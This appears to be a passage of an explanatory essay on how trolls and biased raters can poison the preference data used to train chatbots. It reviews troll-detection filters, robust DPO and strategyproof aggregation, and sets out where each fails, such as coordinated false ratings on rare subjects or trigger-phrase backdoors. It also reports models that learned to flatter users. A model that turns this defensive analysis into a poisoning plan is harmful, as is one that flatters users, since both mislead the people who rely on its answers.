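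When many people behave the same way, the effect depends on the kind of rating. As with trolls, random clicks and blanket thumbs-downs do little harm, but a protest against replies about one election or one war could change the model as a targeted troll campaign would. The protester's rating is as false as the troll's, though it is meant to send the company a message. People who want permission to stop taking their tablets rate sincerely, but they will all push the chatbot in the same direction. The nurse's rating may be the most useful of the five, since it points out a real gap in the answer.

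Asking users to give a reason for their rating would help tell some of these cases apart. The nurse could explain what was missing, but the troll could choose a plausible complaint from the menu, and the person who wanted permission might sincerely call the answer unhelpful.

### Who gives ratings?

Even honest, careful ratings may not represent a chatbot's users. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports the fullest survey of raters, which covered 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, though the association was weak. Users who had given no feedback most often said they hadn't known they could.

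About 63% of the respondents were men, and more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34. These figures may reflect how Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited people more than they reflect raters in general. They recruited through social media, forums for AI enthusiasts and a site for paid research participants, and they wanted people who had given feedback. They warn that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users or even its raters. The survey also dates from ChatGPT's first six months, when only about 15% of American adults had tried it.

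The survey also relied on people's memories. Of those who used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Clicks are much rarer when researchers count them per reply. Shuster and colleagues report that users of the larger version of BlenderBot 3 liked 4.0% of its replies and disliked 3.0%.

How developers collect feedback also affects how satisfied users seem. BlenderBot 3's users clicked approval more often than disapproval, but *WildFeedback* found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and signs of satisfaction in only 5,447. The products were different, but people also have more reason to write another message when something is wrong. A developer who learned only from these follow-up messages would hear mostly from dissatisfied users.

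A small group of keen users can dominate the ratings without any bad intent. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 users each rate 30 replies a month, and the other 90 each rate one. The 10 supply 300 of the 390 ratings, or 77%. If they approve of flattering replies 70% of the time and the others do so 40% of the time, the overall approval rate is 63%, although the average user approves only 43% of the time. The developer could correct this by giving each person's ratings the same total weight, but that would still leave out people who never rate replies.

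## How can a system tell trolls from helpers?

A system can look for ratings that conflict with what other people's ratings would predict, and for users who give many such ratings. In tests with simulated trolls, these checks undid most of the damage. They failed when trolls lied only about things that no honest user had rated, and they can exclude sincere people with unusual opinions. Honest users who reward flattery would pass the checks easily, because many others share their taste.

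### Checking a rating against everyone else's

Ju and colleagues at Meta tested several methods for detecting trolls on a simpler task than training a chatbot. Users submit short messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and the developer uses these labels to train a classifier that labels new messages. A troll attacks this system by submitting false labels instead of false thumbs-up ratings.

Most of the methods begin with cross-validation. The developer splits the examples into, say, three parts, trains a model on two of them and has it predict the labels in the third. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it and so can't have memorised its label. If a user marked an insult as safe but the model gives it a 95% chance of being unsafe, the label is suspect.

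The developer can then delete every suspect example, or keep it and reverse its label. In removal by user, the developer counts how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions and deletes everything sent by users above a set limit. A combined method deletes everything from the worst users, then deletes suspect examples from everyone else.

Ju and colleagues also designed a softer method, which scores each example partly on its own merits and partly on the user's record:

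score = α · t + (1 − α) · T

Here t is the trust in the example, which is the probability that the cross-validation model gave to the user's label. T is the average t of the same user's other examples, and α (alpha) is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. The system leaves out of training any example that scores below a threshold.

Take an ambiguous message with a t of 0.5, and let α be 0.5. From a user whose other examples average 0.9, it scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. From a user who averages 0.3, it scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first and drops the second, although the message and label are the same. If α is 1, the user's record doesn't count and the method becomes removal by example. (A later sentence in the paper gives this value as 0, which contradicts the formula.)

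The soft score can keep a troll's honest work. If the user who averages 0.3 submits an example with a t of 0.9, the example scores 0.6 and stays. The soft score also gives trusted users, including trolls who have earned a high average, some freedom to disagree, because a label with a t of only 0.2 still scores 0.55 if its author averages 0.9.

### Seven kinds of crowd

To compare the methods, Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix from messages that crowdworkers had already labelled correctly. They assigned about 200 messages per experiment to simulated users, roughly ten to each, and made half the users trolls. The classifier was small, with 128 million weights. The table shows its error rate on clean test messages after each kind of filtering; guessing would give 50%. "Perfect removal" uses the researchers' knowledge of which labels were false.

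| Trolls in the data | No filter | By example | By user | By user and example | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard: wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master: the same, with subtle messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy: random label 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
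| Safe: mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe: mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight: subtle unsafe messages marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined method cut the error rate against standard trolls from 31% to 12%, more than four fifths of the improvement that perfect removal would give. Removing whole users did worse than removing single examples because these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly, and losing correct examples does more harm in a small dataset. Reversing suspect labels gave an error rate of 23%, compared with 19% for deleting them.

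The filters also threw out a lot of good data. The combined method caught 83% of the standard trolls' bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad. The filtering was still worthwhile when 40% of all labels were false. When there were no trolls, the same filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%, so filtering could do more harm than good for a developer with very few trolls.

### Trolls who looked trustworthy

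Gaslight trolls submitted only unsafe messages with no obvious bad language and marked them all safe. No method beat ordinary training against them. One method, which Ju and colleagues borrowed from earlier research, matched ordinary training at 21%. It deletes nothing and trains on a blend of the user's label and the model's own prediction. The other methods made the classifier worse.

Cross-validation can expose a false label only if the model has learned the right answer from other users. In this test, the helpers wrote ordinary messages, so the only subtle insults in the data came from trolls, who labeled them "safe". A model trained on some of these insults will predict that the rest are safe too. If it gives that label a probability of 90%, each false label gets a t of 0.9, and the trolls end up with excellent records.

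It is less clear why filtering did more harm than leaving the data alone. Removal by user deleted only examples from trolls, and it caught 63% of them, yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues don't explain why. Each experiment used so few messages that the trolls' remaining examples may have had an unpredictable effect on when training stopped.

The same weakness would affect a chatbot. If only the attacker has rated a claim about an invented animal, cross-validation has nothing to compare the attacker's ratings with. This kind of filter is therefore weakest on the subjects where trolls need the fewest ratings. Developers could help by adding examples labelled by their own staff, but they would first have to guess which subjects the trolls might choose.

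### Tests on real users

Ju and colleagues also tried the approach on 527 messages from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3, using crowdworkers to judge the quality of each message. The soft score identified poor messages better than removal by example did for various values of α, because people who sent one poor message tended to send more.

That result supports looking at a user's record. But users hadn't labelled these messages, so the team had to replace the trust score with the output of an existing safety classifier. The test therefore showed whether the method could find rude people, not whether it could find false ratings.

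Xu and colleagues later applied removal by user to 94,428 real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of the same chatbot. They trained a reward model on these ratings and tested it on messages about which three crowdworkers had all agreed. The reward model was 80.7% accurate without filtering and 82.0% accurate after they dropped users who disagreed too often with the cross-validation model.

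A gain of 1.3 points is small, perhaps because few of these users were trolls, or because the filter missed many of them. Paying people helped much more. A reward model trained on 22,928 judgements from crowdworkers, a quarter as many, reached 88.8% accuracy. Adding the filtered ratings raised this to 89.2%, but lowered the model's accuracy at recognising unsafe messages from 90.4% to 87.6%. The test covered the chatbot's messages in general, so a campaign against one rare answer would barely affect the result.

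### Why a consistent troll can be useful

Cross-validation depends on most people being honest. If trolls outnumber helpers and tell the same lie, the model learns the lie and flags the helpers. Ilagan (2023) proposed a way around this in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, borrowing from the automatic marking of school essays. Human graders differ in strictness, so researchers give each essay to several of them and estimate each grader's habits from the essays they have in common.

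Ilagan did the same with safety labels. Several users label each message, and a statistical method called latent class analysis sorts the messages into two groups from these labels alone. It starts with a rough guess at the groups, estimates how each user tends to label each group, and uses those tendencies to improve the groups. It repeats the last two steps until the results barely change.

Suppose one user marks 91% of the messages in group A as safe and 14% of those in group B. Another marks 35% of group A as safe and 73% of group B. One of them is probably a helper and the other a troll, but we can't tell which from the labels alone, because they would fit equally well if the names of the groups were swapped. Ilagan resolves this by assuming that the larger group is the safe one, arguing that a decent chatbot should produce safe replies more than half the time.

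Once the method knows a user's habits, it can learn even from false labels. A troll who gives the wrong label 95% of the time is as informative as a helper who is right 95% of the time, because the method can reverse the troll's answers. A troll who picks at random 95% of the time and answers correctly otherwise is right 52.5% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss, and reversing those labels doesn't help.

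Ilagan tested latent class analysis with 50 simulated users, each of whom labelled about 20 of 200 messages, so every message had five labels. In the hardest condition, 90% of the users were trolls. If they lied 95% of the time and the helpers made mistakes 5% of the time, 86% of all labels were false, and a majority vote among five random users would be wrong about 98% of the time. Latent class analysis still recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. When that 90% of users labelled mostly at random instead, the method did badly and was sometimes less accurate than a majority vote.

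Ilagan didn't run the methods of Ju and colleagues for comparison because he lacked the computing power. His approach also needs several people to rate the same message, but a chatbot normally writes a new reply for each user, and only that user rates it. A company using it would have to show people's conversations to strangers and ask users for five times as many ratings as with one rater per message.

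Trolls who knew about the method could also exploit it. The model assumes that each user has the same habits across all messages of a kind, so someone who labels honestly on 19 subjects and lies about one would look like a helper with a 5% error rate. If trolls could make most messages in a batch unsafe, the assumption about the larger group would fail, and the system would reverse the helpers' labels instead of the trolls'.

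### From safety labels to preferences

The tests by Ju and colleagues and by Ilagan trained classifiers to recognise unsafe text, and their trolls were simulated. Recent work has moved closer to the data that chatbots learn from. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, studied pairwise comparisons and added one number to the Bradley–Terry model, the rater's reliability c:

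P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( c · (reward of A − reward of B) )

A perfect rater has a reliability, c, of 1, a random rater has 0, and one who reverses every judgement has −1. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, these raters choose A 73%, 50% and 27% of the time, respectively. The method estimates each rater's reliability together with the rewards, so nobody needs to know the right answers in advance.

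The main test used 250,249 judgements about which of two people in photographs was older. Shejole and colleagues added fake raters, up to 44% of the total, including random clickers, raters who always picked the same side, and malicious raters. The methods that estimated raters' reliability held up best, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model got much worse. Without the fakes, the new method put 79.21% of pairs in the right order and the ordinary one 79.01%, so estimating reliability made almost no difference when raters were mostly honest.

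These were good conditions for spotting bad raters, because the original raters averaged 61 comparisons each and each photograph appeared in about 55. In separate simulations, every method did worse when each rater made fewer comparisons. Shejole and colleagues left training a chatbot to future work.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, trained two chat models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 8 and 7 billion parameters. They estimated each annotator's reliability, used it to infer the better reply in each pair, and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. On one dataset, combining this method with direct preference optimization (DPO) raised Llama 3's win rate against an older GPT-4 model from 43.7% to 46.6% on a test of difficult requests, but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

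Part of the benefit probably came from discarding close calls. The team left ties out of training, and the share of pairs that counted as ties rose from 12% to 29%. The annotators sometimes disagreed, but none were trolls, so the experiment shows that reliability scores can work in preference tuning but not that they stop an attack.

A company could also build a test into the product. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users two replies, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's reply more often, while careless users should pick each about half the time. The company estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices and trains only on the attentive users' preferences. A troll who always chose the worse reply would stand out too, but one who chose well except on a favourite subject would pass the test.

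A developer who finds suspect preferences can remove or reverse them. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of cleaning methods, found that removing them worked better. Ilagan's success with reversal is consistent with this, because his method had good evidence that certain users were reliably wrong. Without such evidence, a developer may reverse an honest rating by mistake and create a false one, whereas deleting that rating only loses the information in it.

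No published study seems to have tested a filter yet on false ratings that real trolls gave to a modern chatbot. Even in simulation, most defences for models trained on a fixed set of preferences address random errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, describes deliberate attacks in this setting as a gap in the research.

### New accounts, bought accounts and part-time trolls

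Methods for judging users need a history of each user's behaviour, and most users have very little. In the BlenderBot 3 data that Xu and colleagues analysed, only 19% of conversations contained any rating, and those had roughly two each. Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with the very lowest reliability scores had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate. Filtering users by such scores alone would exclude newcomers because their histories are short.

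One remedy is to start everyone with an average record and adjust it slowly as they give ratings. Suppose the system treats each new user as if they had already given ten ratings with an average trust of 0.6. After one real rating with a trust of 0.2, the user's average is (10 × 0.6 + 0.2) / 11 = 0.56. After 100 such ratings, it is 0.24. This is fair to newcomers, but it lets a troll give a few false ratings from each account and then open another. Trusting only established accounts would prevent that, but the system would then ignore most honest people.

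A troll could instead buy an account that somebody has used honestly for years. If the account has 100 ratings with an average trust of 0.9, and the buyer adds 20 false ratings with a trust of 0.3 each, the average falls only to 0.8. With equal weights in the soft score, each false rating gets about 0.55 and passes a threshold of 0.5. If the system counted only the latest 20 ratings, the false ones would score 0.3 and fail. The system could also restart the record if a new device and location revealed that the account had been sold.

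Part-time trolls are harder to catch because they never change their behaviour abruptly. The standard trolls in SafetyMix were part-time but lied often, four times out of five. A troll who lied only once in 20 times could still do damage if all the lies concerned one answer. A developer could keep a separate record of each user for each subject, but each record would then contain even fewer ratings. It might work better to look for groups of accounts that all praise the same odd claim, since an attack on one answer usually needs many accounts.

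Trolls are easier to tell from helpers when there is more time before training. Shuster and colleagues planned to train BlenderBot 3 in large batches, so they could examine everything a user had done before using any of that user's data. A company that retrains every few hours has to judge users on whatever they have done so far.

### Should the company ban them?

Steve Worswick, who developed the chatbot Mitsuku, tried several ways of dealing with abusive users. Around 30% of the messages people typed to it contained swearing, abuse or sexual content. He first had the bot respond patiently, but this encouraged more bullying. He then introduced a rule that gave offenders five warnings, with a siren, before a ban of a few days. This calmed people down, but visits to his site and its advertising revenue fell.

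Worswick then wrote cheeky comebacks for the bot, and some abusers became friendlier. His rule punished people for messages that anyone can read in a log. False ratings are harder to prove, so a company that banned people for them would sometimes ban customers who honestly disliked its product.

A system can ignore a suspect's ratings without banning the person. The person can keep visiting, and a troll won't realize they need a new account, as they would after a ban. But an honest user whose ratings are ignored will never find out and can't object. Limiting the penalty to a few months would reduce this harm, and ending it would do no damage if the troll had left by then.

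### Privacy

To judge a user's record, the company has to know which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic removes user IDs before it uses rated conversations, but it could first calculate a trust score and attach it to the rating. The company then couldn't trace a suspicious group of ratings to the accounts behind them later, unless it kept the link somewhere else.

Developers who use other people's data may not have this choice. Huang and colleagues note that many public preference datasets leave out annotators' identities. One of their two datasets lacked them, so they treated all the judgements in each of the six positions as if one person had made them. They still got improvements in most tests. This method might pick up some regular differences between annotators, but it could hardly find a troll among thousands of users.

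### Filtering out people who disagree

Because most users aren't trolls, even an accurate filter can remove more helpers than trolls. Suppose 200 of 10,000 raters are trolls, and a filter catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the helpers. It removes 160 trolls and 490 helpers, so about three quarters of the people it removes are helpers. If those 490 were a random selection, the company would lose only some data, but a filter that looks for disagreement will mostly flag people whose opinions or knowledge differ from the majority's.

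Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues measured this problem in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), using three common filters and two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people judged whether chatbot conversations were harmful, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered survey questions about their work, and 40 were spammers.

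On the first set, two of the filters did slightly better than removing nobody, as long as they removed only the worst few per cent of raters. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. Removing more people made the remaining answers less varied and moved their average away from that of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters.

The filters did badly partly because they relied on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always picks the most common answer often agrees with the crowd, so a filter based on agreement may rate them as more reliable than a thoughtful dissenter. These spammers were rushing through paid work, and a troll who wants to avoid detection has even more reason to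 copy the majority.

Asking people the same question twice can also reveal careless raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotators have no stable opinion about what they are judging, and that their answers vary with wording or mood. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators had leaned in a particular direction, so removing them shifted the overall results as well as reducing noise.

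Checking whether a user's ratings are consistent is fairer than checking whether they match other users' ratings. A sincere dissenter will usually give the same unpopular answer again, but a determined troll will too. Suppose a nurse gives a thumbs-down every time a chatbot leaves out a warning, and a troll gives a thumbs-down every time it includes one. Both are consistent, and if most users don't care about warnings, both disagree with the majority, so neither test separates them.

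Some methods are designed to recognise groups of people who disagree for a reason. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates separate correct answers for a majority and a minority, so someone who agrees with the rest of the minority doesn't count as unreliable. In simulations, its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence. As the share of spam rose from 0 to 25%, its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average, and some questions had too few minority raters for it to distinguish an opinion from spam. A brigade of trolls who all told the same lie might also look like a minority with a shared opinion.

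Ratings alone may never separate these cases, so Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using evidence such as how long people spend on each answer and how well they do on questions with known answers. A company could also have experts read a sample of the conversations whose ratings its filter rejected. A pharmacist would need only a few minutes to tell the nurse's accurate complaints from the troll's false ones.

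## What protects a model when hostile ratings get through?

If the earlier example of the two medicines used comparisons instead of single ratings, 160 of 200 honest comparisons might favour the correct answer. Adding 300 false comparisons that slip past a company's filter would cut that answer's support from 80% to 32%. The company can still limit the damage during training, in tests before release, and after release, but most of these defences work better against widespread errors than against an attack on one answer.

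### Correcting for random mistakes

If raters reverse their judgements at random, and the developer knows how often, the developer can cancel the effect without knowing which judgements are wrong. If 80% of people prefer reply A to reply B and random mistakes reverse 20% of all judgements, A's observed support is 68%. A developer who knows the 20% rate can recover the original figure:

true support = (observed support − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8

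Here ε (epsilon) is the rate of reversal. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built this correction into the loss used for DPO. If L is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair of replies, the corrected one is

robust loss = ( (1 − ε) · L(observed order) − ε · L(reversed order) ) / (1 − 2ε)

If the model favours the better reply in a pair by a margin of 1, on the scale that σ converts into a probability, the ordinary loss is 0.313 when the rater chose correctly and 1.313 when the choice was reversed. With ε at 0.2, the robust losses are −0.020 and 1.647. When 80% of judgements are correct and 20% are reversed, the robust loss averages 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss with entirely correct judgements.

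Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Large, a small, old model, to write positive film reviews. They reversed 40% of the comparisons at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average score for positive sentiment was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean data. Even with the correction, a developer facing 40% reversals would in theory need about 25 times as many comparisons as one with clean data.

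Real error rates are unknown and usually lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most between 5% and 20%. On a public set of real preferences, Chowdhury and colleagues tried several values of ε and got the best results with 0.1. The correction doesn't always restore full performance. When *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly reversed 10% to 30% of a set of safety judgements, the corrected loss slowed the damage, but results still dropped noticeably at the higher rates.

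The correction doesn't help against the 300 hostile comparisons about medicines, and it can make the result worse. They make up 0.03% of a training set of a million, and correcting for that rate leaves the correct answer's support at 32%. A cautious developer who set ε to 0.2 would lower it further, to (0.32 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 20%. The formula treats mistakes as evenly spread, so it always increases the lead of whichever answer is ahead. To correct this question properly, the developer would need to know that 60% of its comparisons were false, which would mean having already found the attack.

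The corrected loss also makes every comparison, including the false ones, change the model's weights more. Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because correct comparisons outnumber false ones on average, but they don't on the question the trolls target. The method therefore protects against careless users and trolls who click at random, whose ratings do fairly little harm in a large dataset anyway.

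### Removing the comparisons that could do most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a defence designed for deliberate attacks. In a simplified version of DPO, the developer can calculate before training how much reversing each comparison would change the push on the model's weights, because this depends only on β and on how much the two replies differ. The method then removes the K comparisons whose reversal could do the most harm, without trying to work out which ones are false. K is the largest number of false judgements the developer expects. A softer version keeps these comparisons but reduces their influence on training.

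The main test used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford's Reddit dataset, with 30% of them reversed. The table shows how much each model's choices among prepared replies differed from those of a model trained on clean data, so lower is better. In the second attack, the attacker tried to make training produce a particular model, and every method also included a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

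| Attack | No removal | Less weight | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the most influential comparisons | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Steer towards a chosen model | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

Removal worked very well when the attacker reversed exactly the comparisons it was designed to discard. It reduced the damage by only 9% against the attacker with a target. When attacks were smaller, the loss of honest data and the penalty could do more harm than the attack. The developer must choose K without knowing how many trolls there are, and the mathematical guarantee fails if K is too low.

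A false claim about medicines might easily get past this method. "These are safe to take together" and "these are not safe to take together" differ by only one word, so the calculated difference between them could be small. The developer would then keep the trolls' comparisons and throw out honest ones between replies that have little in common.

### Limiting one user's influence

Neither method accounts for who supplied a comparison. If all 300 came from one account, a cap of five per account on any subject would leave the correct answer with 160 of 205, or 78%. The cap would have no effect if 300 accounts each supplied one.

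A cap limits how many judgements a user contributes, but a system that estimates each user's preferences separately also has to limit how extreme those preferences can be. Suppose five users want a chatbot's warmth set to 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The average and the median, or middle value, are both 5. If the last user claims to want 100, the average rises to 23.2, but the median stays at 5. The median would still be 5 if the last two users both claimed 100, but three colluding users could set it to any value.

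The median protects well against manipulation of qualities that affect every conversation, such as warmth or length. It offers little protection on rare subjects, where most users have given no opinion and trolls may be a majority of those who have.

### What does a guarantee of honesty cost?

A stronger aim is to leave users with no reason to lie. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), raters who understand how a system combines their judgements can have a reason to misreport them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that raters can benefit from misreporting under existing methods for combining diverse preferences.

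In one of the paper's examples, two raters score two possible replies. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 for each quality, while reply B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1.0 to 0.75. If the first pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater then gets a reply worth 0.75 to them instead of 0.5, and the second gets one worth 0. In the worst case, one strategic rater among many can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

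Preventing this completely can greatly reduce how well the model satisfies its raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method (one that never rewards lying) with k raters may achieve only 1/k of the average satisfaction possible. With 100 raters, that is 1%. The proof relies on a 1970s theorem about voting. Roughly, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose only between two fixed options. That voter may like something everyone else hates, and both options may be bad.

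This is a worst case, and the loss would be much smaller if people mostly agreed. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies a version called random dictatorship, which follows one rater picked at random. Raters can't gain by lying, because a rater's report counts only if they are picked, and then they get what they asked for. But if 1% of the raters are trolls, there is a 1% chance that a troll decides everything.

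Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their method estimates each rater's preferences, allows for uncertainty in the estimates, and takes the median for each quality. It assumes that the developer can adjust each quality independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them longer. A rater may still gain something by lying, but the maximum gain shrinks as they give more comparisons, halving when the number of comparisons quadruples. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls strict strategyproofness too restrictive and also only limits the gain from lying.

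These conditions don't suit a public chatbot, which has millions of users who rarely rate anything. Part of the median method's error bound grows with the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. *Users as Annotators* notes that research on raters' incentives typically assumes contracted professionals, whom a developer can ask for hundreds of judgements.

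A strategyproof system removes the benefit of exaggerating or pretending, which would help against a company's rivals or political campaigners who misstate their views to gain influence. It would still accept an honest report from a troll who really wants the chatbot to be harmful, and the only protection then is that the median limits how far that one person can move the result.

### Do other reward signals keep ratings in check?

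Separate scores for helpfulness and safety can outweigh hostile ratings, but only if they carry enough weight in the total. OpenAI considers whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It says the relative weights of these signals affect the result.

A signal with a small weight can still dominate the total score if its own scores vary more. Suppose the possible replies to a question differ by up to 0.1 in helpfulness and up to 0.5 in predicted hearts. With Meta's heavier setting (0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts), helpfulness can change the total by up to 0.07 and hearts by up to 0.15. The reply with the most predicted hearts will usually win, even though hearts have less than half the weight of helpfulness. This can also happen gradually, as training makes all the replies about equally helpful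 and the remaining differences come mostly from the ratings.

The developer can reduce this problem by rescaling the signals so that their scores vary equally, and by rechecking the balance during training. A stricter rule would give a reply no credit for popularity if its safety or accuracy score fell below a fixed minimum, so no number of false upvotes could offset the low score. Neither measure helps if the safety and accuracy scores don't reflect a reply's errors.

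### Comparing the new version with the old one

Before release, the company can give the new and previous versions the same prompts and check where their answers differ. If the advice on two medicines has changed from "don't combine them" to "they're safe together", the company can spot the change without knowing which answer is right, then ask a pharmacist. But if an earlier attack has already changed the previous version, both will give the same false answer. Comparing the new version with several older ones would make a slow campaign easier to spot.

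A general test of 10,000 prompts probably won't include those medicines. The company could choose extra subjects to test by looking for sudden increases in the number of ratings since the last release. A subject that normally gets 200 ratings and now has 500 deserves a closer look, even if the filter found nothing wrong with any of them. Trolls could spread their ratings over several months to avoid a sudden increase, but the company might then retrain before they finished.

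The number of answers tested also matters, because a chatbot may give a false answer only occasionally. If the company asks the question 20 times, it has a 97% chance of seeing a claim that appears in 16% of answers, the highest rate that Hillel and colleagues reached for a false claim. If the claim appears in 1% of answers, 20 tries give only an 18% chance, and the company would need about 300 for a 95% chance. Tests will miss a claim that appears only after a secret trigger phrase unless someone includes the phrase. The company could look for unusual phrases that recur in rated conversations and add them to its test prompts.

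### Looking for changes in wording

Counting words can reveal a change that nobody thought to test for. In 10,000 replies from each version of the model, for example, "bye" would appear about 72 times before Meta's training on hearts and 280 times after, a difference too large to be chance.

OpenAI discovered its models' habit of mentioning goblins partly through luck. Its check for verbal habits included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few mentions and asked for those words to be included. Comparing every word in the two versions' replies wouldn't depend on someone guessing the right words, but it would produce false alarms. If the company checked 50,000 words and flagged any increase that chance alone would produce once in a thousand times, it would expect about 50 flags even if nothing had changed. People also have to read examples of how the flagged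 words are used, since OpenAI found that most of its models' mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Word counts work well for detecting a distinctive style or an unusual brand name, but a false medical answer can use only ordinary words. To find false answers, the company could have another model compare the two versions' answers and flag contradictions. That would cost more and still cover only the questions someone had asked.

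### Releasing slowly and going back

A company can give a new version to a small share of users first and expand the release if nothing goes wrong. Suppose this first group has a million conversations a day. A fault that affects one conversation in a hundred will appear 10,000 times a day, and people will probably complain. If only one conversation in a million concerns the two medicines, one person a day may get the false answer. That person probably asked because they didn't know, so they may not notice the error. A slow release limits the harm from common faults such as flattery or abuse, but it may not reveal a rare false claim.

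Once the company discovers a fault, it can return to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This removes the effect from the chatbot but leaves the false ratings in the training data. The company has to find and delete them, or the next version may learn the same thing again. If it has used the faulty version's replies as training examples, as OpenAI did with replies about goblins, it has to remove those too. To do this, it needs records of which ratings and which model's replies went into each version.

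### Have OpenAI's new release rules worked?

After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI changed how it approves releases. Its safety tests could already block a launch, but they mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. It had used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mostly to track progress. OpenAI promised to treat both, along with problems in reliability and personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch, and it began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

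OpenAI had let a good A/B test with users outweigh its staff testers' doubts about the update. The change most relevant to hostile ratings is its commitment since then to block a launch over testers' judgements or indirect measurements, even if the A/B test looks good. Trolls who voted for the new version during the test could therefore no longer secure its release by themselves.

OpenAI also planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try a version before its general release. Volunteers may notice things that staff miss, but trolls can volunteer too. Like the other changes, volunteer testing is most likely to catch faults that show up in many conversations. A tester who chats with the model for an afternoon would notice constant flattery but be very unlikely to ask about the trolls' two medicines.

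OpenAI's later account of the goblins gives mixed evidence on whether the changes worked. The company released GPT-5.1 about six months after announcing the changes, yet the habit reached users, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4. Hands-on testing worked better with GPT-5.5, when employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. OpenAI says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour.

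This was a weak test of the new rules, because a few goblins are mostly harmless and may not justify blocking a launch. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives sycophancy scores for successive releases or describes a launch that the rules stopped. To show that the changes worked, the company could publish those scores and report cases in which it acted on testers' doubts despite good A/B test results. It could also plant a harmless fault in a test version without telling the testers and see whether the process caught it.

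### What official guidance requires

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) presents the classification that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses for attacks on predictive AI systems, such as image classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. For generative systems, it lists targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning among the attacks on a system's integrity. Trying to plant one false claim through ratings would count as targeted poisoning, and trying to make the claim depend on a trigger phrase would count as backdoor poisoning.

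The document also describes defences and their limitations, but companies are not legally required to follow it, and it doesn't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. A developer can use it to describe a possible attack by trolls, but not to decide how strong the evidence of poisoning must be before cancelling a release.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a voluntary list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition includes data and model poisoning, which covers tampering with the data used for pretraining or fine-tuning. It recommends tracking where training data came from. A company would also need these records to remove bad ratings after a rollback.

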